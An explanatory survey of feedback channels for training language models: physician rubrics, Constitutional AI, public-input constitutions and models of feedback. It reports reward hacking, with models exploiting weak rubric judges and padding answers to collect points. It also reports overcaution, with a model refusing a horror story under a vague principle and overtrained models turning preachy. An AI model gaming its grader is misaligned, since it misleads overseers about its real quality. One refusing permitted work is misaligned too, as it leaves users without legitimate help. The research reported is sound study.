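Differences in strictness between doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance. Doctors split on 28.0% of cases when the question was ambiguous or left out something important, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain and 13.4% when the only uncertainty was medical, with no settled answer. Clearer questions would therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, but missing information explained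 only about 3% of the variation. No doctor graded the same case twice, so it is unknown how often a doctor would have reached a different verdict the second time.

Training requires a single reward number for each answer. In 94% of the cases only two physicians gave a verdict, so when they disagreed there was no majority to follow.

### Training on the score

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI data company Scale AI used rubrics for reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 answers to a question, an LLM judge checks each one against the question's rubric, and the weighted sum of the criteria an answer meets becomes its reward. GRPO then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more probable. If the two answers about the baby were the whole group, the average would be 0.45, and training would make A more probable and B less probable.

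The researchers worded the negative criteria positively, so that an answer earns points for avoiding a mistake. "Recommends aspirin" would become "doesn't recommend aspirin" and be worth +8. With 28 points now available, A would score 0.86 and B 0.36.

The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on about 20,000 medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. GPT-4o, rather than clinicians, wrote the rubrics from reference answers, which served as a substitute for expert advice. It produced an average of 7.5 criteria per question and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient needs, the rubric requires "about 150 mEq" because the reference answer recommends that dose. If the reference answer were wrong, training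 would reward the wrong dose.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked better than the weighted sum. On HealthBench, the resulting model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on the judge's ratings without a rubric.

A smaller experiment included rubrics written by physicians. The researchers trained models on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others. In every row below, the judge gave a single rating.

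| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics did no better than those written by a model with a reference answer to work from. The table gives no margins of error, so the difference between the last two rows may be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini also graded answers in both training and the final test, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have scored well on both.

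In another test, removing the pitfall criteria left the score unchanged at 37.2%. The researchers suggest that language models write weak pitfall criteria because anticipating a dangerous mistake often takes human experience. The result therefore doesn't show that a doctor's warning about aspirin would be useless.

### Credit for things the answer doesn't contain

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, including several of the same Scale AI researchers, checked how far the judge's mistakes distort training. They had three stronger models from different companies recheck its verdicts. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the reward kept rising while the stronger models' scores levelled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the model being trained had just started earning credit for. On medical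 questions, the share of these criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The judge gave full credit for half of a two-part criterion, counted something the answer only implied as stated, or accepted something that was merely related. In the baby example, an answer whose only question was about the child's age might still earn all 6 points. *MetaRubric* (2026) also found that judges gave high marks when the required information was missing. Judges that compare whole answers can make the opposite mistake and overlook a correction, as in the research on users' replies.

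A better judge can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three strong models compare the original model's answers with those of the medical model trained with the better judge. The three models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the original's on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

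The researchers suspect that the decline comes from what the rubrics reward. In a sample of the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to including something and 8.6% to avoiding a fault or being verifiably correct. In HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer needs but can hardly list every way it could mislead. The researchers acknowledge that they found a correlation and haven't shown that this imbalance caused the decline.

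### Padding an answer to collect points

A weighted sum also lets minor advice make up for a serious omission. Suppose the rubric for the feverish baby had five more criteria worth 2 points each, such as dressing the baby lightly. Answer A meets none of them and now scores 16 out of 30, or 0.53. A long answer could leave out the urgent warning and still score 20 out of 30, or 0.67, by including all the minor advice, asking for the baby's age and temperature, and explaining hydration.

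*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same effect in a trained model. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on medical rubrics and tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria specific to each conversation, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the criteria that physicians had agreed on for many conversations, which the researchers had kept out of training. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both shared criteria for that case, one of which requires that a referral to urgent care not be buried in text.

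Clinicians tend to write much shorter answers than models do. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, experts' answers averaged 94 words, compared with 200 to 500 for a typical model's. But length was not the main problem in the Qwen experiment, since cutting the trained model's answers by 42% left its score on the shared criteria about the same.

The weighted sum had more effect. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to mention an extra item without discussing it, the reward rose by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points. Training on this reward does little to teach a model when a baby needs urgent care if a list of household tips scores higher.

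Their remedy keeps the criteria but divides them into a few groups, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. A DeepSeek model, not a clinician, did the scoring. A model trained this way scored 36.8 on the shared criteria instead of 26.0, and its answer about the baby was half as long and met both criteria. It still scored well below the untrained model's 54.1, but it beat that model on the criteria specific to each conversation.

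*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a simpler defence: leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model can't rely on a fixed template to earn the same points every time. Neither remedy adds a warning to the rubric if its writer didn't think of it.

### Whether a model can write a doctor's rubric

Involving physicians in every question is expensive, so most of this research trains models with rubrics that language models wrote. Tests in 2026 give mixed evidence on how well these can replace rubrics written by experts.

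For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers to general requests such as coding and chat, and had people write a rubric for each request without seeing the answers. AI judges picked the better answer about 58% of the time with rubrics they wrote themselves, and human rubrics raised their accuracy by 27 percentage points. The models were good at checking stated requirements but often missed implied ones, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. The researchers had selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

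*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics for 105 HealthBench questions. Three language models each wrote a rubric from the question alone. GPT-5.6-Terra, a recent OpenAI model, answered the questions and then edited its answers to meet every criterion in the model-written rubric. If that rubric captured what HealthBench's physicians wanted, the edited answers should also have met more of the physicians' criteria.

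When GPT-5.6-Terra edited its answers to meet the model-written criteria, they barely improved on the physicians' criteria. With rubrics from Anthropic's Opus 5, the edited answers met 11% of the physicians' criteria they had previously failed. With the other two models' rubrics, the improvement was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When GPT-5.6-Terra instead edited its answers to fail every model-written criterion, they then failed 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had previously met. A developer could therefore use these rubrics to notice that a model is getting worse, but would gain little by training a strong model to satisfy them.

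This seems to conflict with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that rubrics written by a model worked as well as those written by physicians. But they trained a much weaker model, which may have lacked the basics that both kinds of rubric cover, and their best model-written rubrics drew on reference answers. Skalnes and colleagues also treat the physicians' rubrics as the standard, although two physicians might have written different ones.

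Developers can also apply physicians' judgements to questions that no physician has seen. *Health-SCORE* (2026) condenses criteria that physicians have checked into a general set and uses it as a training reward. However, general criteria may lose the detail that made the originals useful. When Gunjal and colleagues trained with one fixed list for every question, with items such as "response is concise", the results were worse than with rubrics written for each question. *ConRub-Med* (2026) builds a separate rubric for each question in several steps. Two medical experts rated the resulting criteria as more clinically relevant than those from a single model.

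### ChatGPT's responses to people in distress

These experiments trained research models, but clinicians have also contributed to a change in ChatGPT, a product that the public uses. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes their part in an update to how ChatGPT's default model responds to signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts and unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to 3 October 2025. Users' ratings are a poor guide in such conversations, because someone with a delusion may well prefer an answer that confirms it.

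OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing what these conversations look like and how the model should and shouldn't respond. It asked outside experts to review its definitions and policies. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part in the wider project. Each did one or more of the following: write ideal responses, analyse the model's responses, rate how safe they were, or give general advice.

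The account doesn't explain how this work became training data. A developer could use ideal responses for fine-tuning, and use ratings to build preference pairs or train a reward model. OpenAI says only that the taxonomies helped it teach the model and track its performance, so outsiders can't tell whether it used rubric scores as a reward.

The company reported three kinds of result:

| Subject of the conversation | Reduction in faulty responses in recent use | Reduction in undesired responses, as judged by clinicians | Responses that passed an automated test, before and after |
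|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The first and third columns compare the update with an earlier version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. They reviewed more than 1,800 responses to especially difficult conversations. Their verdicts are the closest thing here to an independent check, but OpenAI doesn't report how often either model gave an undesired response, so a 39% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to about 6% or from 80% to about 49%.

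OpenAI ran all these measurements itself. It used its own taxonomies both to teach the model and to define a faulty response in the first and third columns, so if the taxonomies overlooked a kind of harm, neither column would measure it. The 65% reduction for self-harm reflects both the new model and other safeguards that the company introduced at about the same time.

Measurement is difficult partly because these conversations are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users, or 700 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would produce about 1,000 false alarms per million users, more than the number of real cases. Risk can also build up over many messages that each look harmless. In a separate account of its work on such conversations, OpenAI calls recognising this "a difficult, long-term challenge".

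The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. OpenAI says that measuring these disagreements helps it align the model with sound clinical judgement, but it does not say whose judgement it followed when the clinicians disagreed.

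## Members of the public writing a model's principles

A general principle such as "don't help people break the law" applies to any conversation, unlike a clinician's rubric, which is written for one question. But the principle is only one sentence, and training needs thousands of examples.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic had language models produce those examples. The researchers wrote a short list of principles about avoiding harm, which they called a constitution. Models used it first to revise answers and later to compare them.

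### One sentence, thousands of labels

The procedure starts with a model that has learned to be helpful but has not learned to refuse harmful requests. In the researchers' example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then prompt the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. When prompted to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it advises against hacking. The researchers collected four successive revisions for each of about 183,000 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. They then fine-tuned a model on the revised answers, and on ordinary helpful answers so that it stayed useful.

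This method resembles the one that revised summaries using annotators' criticism, except that the model criticises its own answers. Its criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were generally less harmful than the originals. With large models, leaving out the criticism made no noticeable difference.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. An LLM judge reads both along with one randomly drawn principle, such as a request to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities that the judge gives to "A" and "B" become the label. If it gives A 80%, the loss for the reward model is

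$$-\bigl[\,0.8\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)+0.2\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)\,\bigr],$$

which is smallest when A's reward exceeds B's by $\ln 4$, or about 1.4. A single labeller's choice gives no such indication of doubt, and Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than forcing each one to 0 or 1. When the judge reasoned in writing first, it became almost certain of every choice. The researchers then limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because the trained model otherwise gave more extreme answers.

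The reward model learned from 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then worked as it does with labellers' rankings. Each of the 16 principles determined about 11,400 labels, so a developer who rewrites one can generate thousands of new labels without paying anyone to compare answers again. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles because overtrained models had become preachy, telling users who asked offensive questions that "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The new wording discouraged overreaction and seemed to help, although the researchers didn't measure the effect.

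Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm. But the comparison gave the new method an advantage, because the people who supplied those judgements had tended to reward evasive answers such as "I can't answer that", while the crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explained their objections.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way and suggest that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them.

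### A thousand Americans vote on a chatbot's rules

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, asked members of the public to write a constitution (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, but it couldn't match them by race.

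The researchers also required participants to have read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family in recent months, because pilot runs without this filter had attracted more junk submissions. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it. But hearing of a product takes much less interest than reading about the technology and discussing it. People who don't follow the subject could not vote, though a chatbot's behaviour may affect them too.

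Participants voted on Polis, a website that shows people one statement at a time and asks them to agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes, they could add statements for others to vote on. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything a constitution can't control, which left 275 statements. For example, they rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because a new principle wouldn't give the model a way to report it.

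### Majority support and support across groups

The researchers then needed a rule for choosing among the 275. The simplest would be to take the statements with the most votes in favour, but a large group could then outvote a small one every time. They used a measure called group-aware consensus instead. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they voted, and multiplies together the estimated chances that a member of each group agrees with statement $s$:

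$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

Suppose 900 of 1,000 participants belong to one group and 100 to the other, and there is room for only one more principle. The figures are invented, but participants did vote on statements like these.

| Statement | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Total in favour | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare | 96% | 20% | 884 | 0.19 |
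| The AI should admit to flaws | 85% | 90% | 855 | 0.77 |

A vote count selects the first statement and group-aware consensus selects the second.

The channels described earlier also combine the judgements of people who disagree, though less visibly. If 884 of 1,000 labellers prefer one answer to another, the gap between the two answers' rewards that best fits their choices is the same whether the 116 who disagree are spread across the population or nearly all belong to one community.

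Group-aware consensus has weaknesses too. Its scores depend partly on how many groups the software finds. A statement that 90% of every group supports scores 0.81 with two groups, the number found in this experiment, but 0.66 with four. The groups also reflect voting patterns, not personal characteristics, so the rule gives blind people no special protection if they are spread across both groups.

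Requiring agreement also leaves the hardest questions open. Participants voted on a statement that the AI should put the common good before individual rights, and on another that it should do the reverse. Neither had enough support across the groups to enter the constitution, which therefore doesn't address the conflict. Meaning Alignment's *OpenAI x DFT* describes an OpenAI-funded process that focused on divisive cases instead, such as a user asking for advice about abortion. The organisers collected views from 500 Americans and compiled those the process identified as the "wisest" into what they call a moral graph.

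### From three remarks about disability to one principle

Several participants asked for a chatbot that works for disabled people. None of the 21 starting statements mentioned this, so the idea came from the participants. The table shows the steps from their idea to the model's training.

| Stage | What happened to the idea | What the researchers decided |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participants submitted three similar statements, including "AI should be accessible for people with disabilities" | Who could take part and which examples they would see |
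| Moderation | All three remained | Which statements to remove or rewrite |
| Selection | The idea had enough support in both groups | To use group-aware consensus, with a cut-off of about 0.72 |
| Merging | The three became one statement asking the AI to be "understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible" | That they expressed the same idea and should count once |
| Rewording | The statement became an instruction beginning "Choose the response that is most understanding of" | How to turn a rule for the AI into a choice between two answers |
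| Training | An LLM judge applied the instruction to pairs of answers | Which prompts to use, and to give every principle the same weight |

The researchers had counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They matched the number mainly because a text of similar length was less likely to disrupt a training method designed for the original. After they merged statements, 75 principles remained.

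In an invented example, a blind user asks during training which of two phones has the longer battery life. One answer refers to the taller bar in a chart, and the other gives the hours in a sentence. If the judge happens to draw the disability principle, it should prefer the second answer. If Anthropic used as many comparisons as in the original experiment, the judge would have applied each of the 75 principles to about 2,400 of them. If the researchers had kept the three statements separate, the judge would have applied their shared idea about three times as often.

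Rewording can also change what a statement means. One participant wrote "Never sexually harass", which a moderator expanded to "The AI should never sexually harass users." Under the final principle, the judge chooses the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". This replaces a ban on conduct with a comparison of how users would see two responses, so the judge has to prefer one even if both are harassing. Huang and colleagues tried to limit their own influence by having two or three people do the sorting and merging independently before agreeing on a result, but they didn't ask participants to approve the finished text.

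### Two constitutions, two models

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the public's 75 principles beside the company's 58. About half of the concepts overlap. The public's text emphasises objectivity and accessibility more, and more often describes behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. Anthropic's text includes warnings against giving medical advice and four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less wealthy societies. The researchers supplied 21 statements, including one about respecting non-Western perspectives, but the public's constitution contains no such principle. This omission shows a drawback of consulting people in only one country about a product used in many.

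The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the prompts and the human data on helpfulness. In the tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, people talked to two models at once and chose the better response at each turn. The researchers converted these choices into scores using Elo, a rating system from chess.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
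|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

On the usual Elo scale, a difference of 22 points means that people would choose the Anthropic version about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this only just statistically significant and treat the models as equivalent. (They label the score "harmfulness" in one place, but their discussion treats it as harmlessness.)

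The clearest difference was on BBQ, a test that asks questions without giving enough information to answer them and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes. The public's model was less biased in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. The researchers suggest that the emphasis on accessibility may explain this, which is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a model without the disability principle. The many principles about being objective could also have made the model more willing to say it didn't know.

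The two models' opinions most resembled those of the same US political groups. But the public's model was two to three percentage points less representative of every group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions. The public had asked for an impartial chatbot, and one that declines to take sides will match fewer people's answers in an opinion survey.

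Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, but they wrote prompts designed to bring out differences. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model said no and gave reasons, while the other said it had no view on such claims. In this case, the public's emphasis on facts seems to have produced a better answer.

Other answers show what can go wrong when a judge applies a vague principle literally. One principle favours the response that is "least scary", and the public's model refused to write a scary story about death. People who want a chatbot that isn't frightening probably don't want it to refuse requests for horror fiction. Another principle favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". The public's model said it was designed to learn continuously when asked whether it could learn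 new things. The model trained on Anthropic's text said, more accurately, that it didn't learn from new experiences. A judge following this principle would favour a claim to be learning, even though honesty is called for several times in the same constitution.

Some principles are too general to be misread in this way, but they give the judge little guidance. Examples are "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" and "Choose the response that is most acceptable." Nearly everyone can agree with these principles, so a rule that selects for agreement will tend to include them.

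### Judging answers instead of writing rules

OpenAI avoided some of this vagueness by asking people about particular answers. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and around a third of whom were in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, explained the rankings, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer. They didn't read the Model Spec, OpenAI's document defining how its models should behave.

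To compare people's rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking apply the Spec to rank the same answers. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Some of the agreement may come from the model's training rather than the Spec's text, because GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from data on human preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that this probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec.

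OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and tested whether the wording brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the feedback and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But one researcher couldn't read all the comments from a much larger group.

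OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the announcement, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, both describe an example of each outcome. The adopted change clarified that OpenAI's existing permission for general persuasive political content covers content for a broad audience about any politician, party or topic. The other two proposals would have let the model do more. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had better safeguards.

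OpenAI didn't treat the rankings as binding because participants judged each answer in isolation, so someone who approved of erotica hadn't considered how to keep it from children. However, the company didn't ask participants about that problem or check that its proposals matched what they meant. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI describes the Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, so a change to its wording only affects a model through later training.

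### Keeping the disagreement

In January 2026, OpenAI published the criteria that participants in the same study had rated and written. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents them in two versions, covering 986 prompts. The full version keeps about 15 criteria per prompt, including contradictory ones. The core version usually keeps four that are popular and compatible.

One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny (one man married to several women) in rural Senegal. Under the full version's criteria, the model should leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and should explain the Islamic context. The core version includes neither criterion, but does include one that the model should mention gender equality. A language model did much of the work of selecting the criteria for the core version, with human review. Hitzig and colleagues warn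 that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

The full version still has to combine participants' opinions into a single weight for each criterion. Participants rated criteria from −10 to +10, and a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, its weight is $5 \times 2 = 10$. A criterion that a participant wrote was rated only by that person, so a single rating of 10 gives it the same weight as an average rating of 5 from 16 people.

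To test the scores, the researchers had 982 people, some of them new to the study, rank fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about three-quarters of the pairs, and the two versions did almost equally well. The researchers present CoVal as a way to measure how far a model's behaviour is from what different people want, and caution that a higher score isn't always better.

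### Who has the last word

There are reasons to consult the public even if its rules are no better than those a company's staff would write. Bai and colleagues point out that a developer can't avoid choosing some principles, even if they stay hidden. Huang and colleagues add that the people a system harms are well placed to recognise the harm. They also draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people who disagree about principles may still accept the result of a fair procedure. A written constitution also makes objections easier, since anyone can read 75 sentences and dispute one of them, while tens of thousands of preference pairs are too many for a person to read and summarise.

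The companies controlled the steps that determined the result. Anthropic's researchers and their partners set the cut-off and wrote the final sentences, and OpenAI's reviewers could reject a change that many participants wanted. OpenAI lists legitimacy among the study's weaknesses because people may find a process with so many automated steps hard to understand. Both companies reduced this problem somewhat by releasing the data. An outsider can apply a different rule to the Polis votes and see which principles would have made the list, but only Anthropic can retrain its model on them.

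## Ways of modelling feedback as communication

Every channel described so far depends on an assumption about what people mean by their feedback. Developers who train a reward model on rankings assume that labellers usually choose the answer with the higher reward. When Cursor trains its models, it assumes that programmers keep code because it is good. If such an assumption is wrong, the model learns something people did not intend to teach it.

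Researchers have turned several such assumptions into mathematical models, often with a robot as the learner. The four below interpret the same complaint quite differently. Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot whether she needs a visa for Japan. It writes 600 words, and she replies, "That is too long." (The traveller and all the numbers about her are invented.)

### Evidence of a hidden reward

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats feedback as a choice that reveals what a person values. The person has a reward function $r$, which gives a number to everything a robot might do, but the robot can't observe it. She picks the option that leads to the behaviour with the highest reward, though she sometimes makes mistakes. The options don't have to be listed for her. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so switching it off is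 evidence that whatever the robot was about to do had a low reward.

To use this model, a practitioner has to specify the set of options $C$ and a grounding function $\psi$, which maps each option to the behaviour that would follow from it. The probability that the person picks option $c$ rises exponentially with its expected reward:

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\bigl(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[r(\psi(c))]\bigr)}{\sum_{c' \in C}\exp\bigl(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[r(\psi(c'))]\bigr)}$$

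Here $\beta$ measures how reliably people pick the best option, and is unrelated to the drift penalty that uses the same letter. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, so their feedback reveals nothing. When the only options are two answers and $\beta = 1$, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula. Bayes' rule then multiplies each candidate reward's prior probability by the probability of the feedback under that reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

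Suppose the traveller has one of two reward functions:

| What she wants | The 600 words stay | 200-word summary | One sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| One sentence | 0 | 1 | 3 |

She could say nothing, which leaves the 600 words as they are. She could say "Just one sentence, please." Or she could say "That is too long," which fits both shorter versions, so it grounds to an equal chance of each. If she wants a summary, these three options have expected rewards of 0, 0 and 1, in that order, and with $\beta = 1$ she says "That is too long" 58% of the time. If she wants one sentence, the expected rewards are 0, 3 and 2, and she makes the same complaint 26% of the time. If both wishes were equally likely beforehand, the complaint raises the probability that she wants a summary to 69%.

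The probability rises because someone who wanted one sentence would probably have asked for it. This inference is called pragmatic reasoning. Jeon and colleagues give the example of the instruction "Do not go into the water." A robot could obey by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have said so.

The conclusion depends on which options the practitioner lists. Without "Just one sentence, please," the two probabilities become 73% and 88%, and the same complaint now implies a 55% probability that the person wants one sentence. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk, since nobody observes the options a person had in mind. The conclusion also depends on $\beta$, which the practitioner has to choose. With all three options and $\beta = 3$, the probability that the person wants a summary is 95%.

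The same approach works for buttons. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does compared with their expectations. A thumbs-down therefore suggests that the answer was worse than the user expected, and a user who is used to one-line replies may give a thumbs-down to an answer that others find short. The choice of channel, which the researchers call a meta-choice, can also be evidence. The traveller, for example, typed a complaint when she could have closed the app.

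A robot can also use the model to decide which kind of feedback to request. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were most informative at first, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. OpenAI also trained InstructGPT on demonstrations first and then on comparisons.

### Instructions and descriptions

The traveller's complaint could apply to one answer or to every answer she gets from now on. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes instructions, which tell an agent what to do, from descriptions, which tell it what is valuable. It finds that which works better depends on how long the agent will act without further guidance.

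Their example is mushroom picking. The speaker knows how much each colour and pattern is worth, and the listener chooses one mushroom from each patch of three. A listener told to take the spotted red one does so, but has to pick at random in any patch that lacks one. A listener told that blue is worth −2 can use this in every patch. The speaker tries to maximise the listener's average reward over $H$ patches, a number the researchers call the horizon:

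$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \left(1-\frac{1}{H}\right)U_{\text{future}}$$

$U_{\text{present}}$ is the expected reward in the current patch, and $U_{\text{future}}$ is the expected reward in a later one.

Suppose the instruction "Cut that to 200 words" earns a reward of 2 on the visa answer and 0 on later ones, while the description "I'm on my phone, so long answers are hard to read" earns 1 on every answer. If the traveller asks only one question, the instruction earns more. Over two questions, both average 1 per answer. Over four, the description still averages 1, but the instruction averages 0.5.

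Sumers and colleagues tested whether people adapt in this way. They had 99 participants play mushroom guides, each advising 28 tourists by choosing messages from menus. Each tourist would visit one patch the guide could see, then zero, one or three unknown patches. Nearly all the guides used both instructions and descriptions. They favoured instructions when the tourist would visit only the visible patch, and descriptions otherwise.

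The researchers then compared ways of interpreting the 2,772 messages. A literal listener, which took each message at face value, would earn an average of 0.79 in later patches. Two listeners that assumed a fixed horizon would earn 0.83 and 0.91, and one that inferred both the speaker's horizon and the mushrooms' values would earn 0.94. This last listener treated an instruction as a sign that the speaker was thinking mainly of the present patch, so it generalised from instructions cautiously. These results probably overstate how well the method works, because every message on the menus had a fixed meaning that both sides knew, and the researchers tuned the listeners on the same participants' messages.

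"That is too long" is harder to classify than anything on those menus because "that" refers to one answer, while "long" describes a feature many answers share. C3PO, the method for remarks like the one about emojis, uses GPT-4 to decide where a remark applies. Sumers and colleagues' approach would also use the remark's wording as evidence.

Treating the complaint as a description creates another problem, because if each extra word has a fixed negative value, the best answer is an empty one. Luo and colleagues had similar trouble with comments about length.

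### Teaching in a dialogue

A chatbot that can't tell what the traveller wants could ask her. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) trained language models to make better use of a conversation with someone who knows more than they do. The term "social meta-learning" comes from research on how children learn to learn from other people.

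In the researchers' main experiments, a "student" model tried to solve a mathematics problem in a conversation of up to four turns with a "teacher" model. Only the teacher had the correct answer, and it gave guidance that went beyond labels. The conversation earned a reward of 1 if the student reached the solution and 0 if it didn't, and reinforcement learning made the student's replies in successful conversations more likely. The teacher could be an untrained copy of the student, and using a stronger teacher during training made little difference.

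In this channel, the model learns how to respond to remarks in general, whereas the other channels use the teacher's remarks as a reward or a corrected answer. When a user later complains about an answer, the complaint affects the rest of that conversation but doesn't change the model's parameters.

Cook and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-3-12B on 2,000 competition problems. On its first attempt at new problems, it did about as well as a model trained to answer in a single turn, but it gained more from the teacher's feedback over later turns. Training on mathematics also helped the model use feedback on code. Another test compared problems stated in full with problems whose details arrived over several messages, as they might from a real user.

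| Mathematics problems | Before training | Trained on single answers | Trained on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 92.0% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Revealed in stages | 62.7% | 63.7% | 69.9% |

Training on conversations helped when the details arrived in stages, but the model still did far worse than when it had the full problem.

This training alone did little to make the model ask questions. The researchers therefore added an earlier stage, Q-priming, in which they replaced some of the student's wrong attempts with questions and fine-tuned the model on the resulting conversations. They generated these questions by showing the student model the teacher's private information and prompting it to write an informative question. After both stages, the model was over five times more likely to ask a clarifying question on problems revealed one part at a time, and it made far fewer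 premature attempts.

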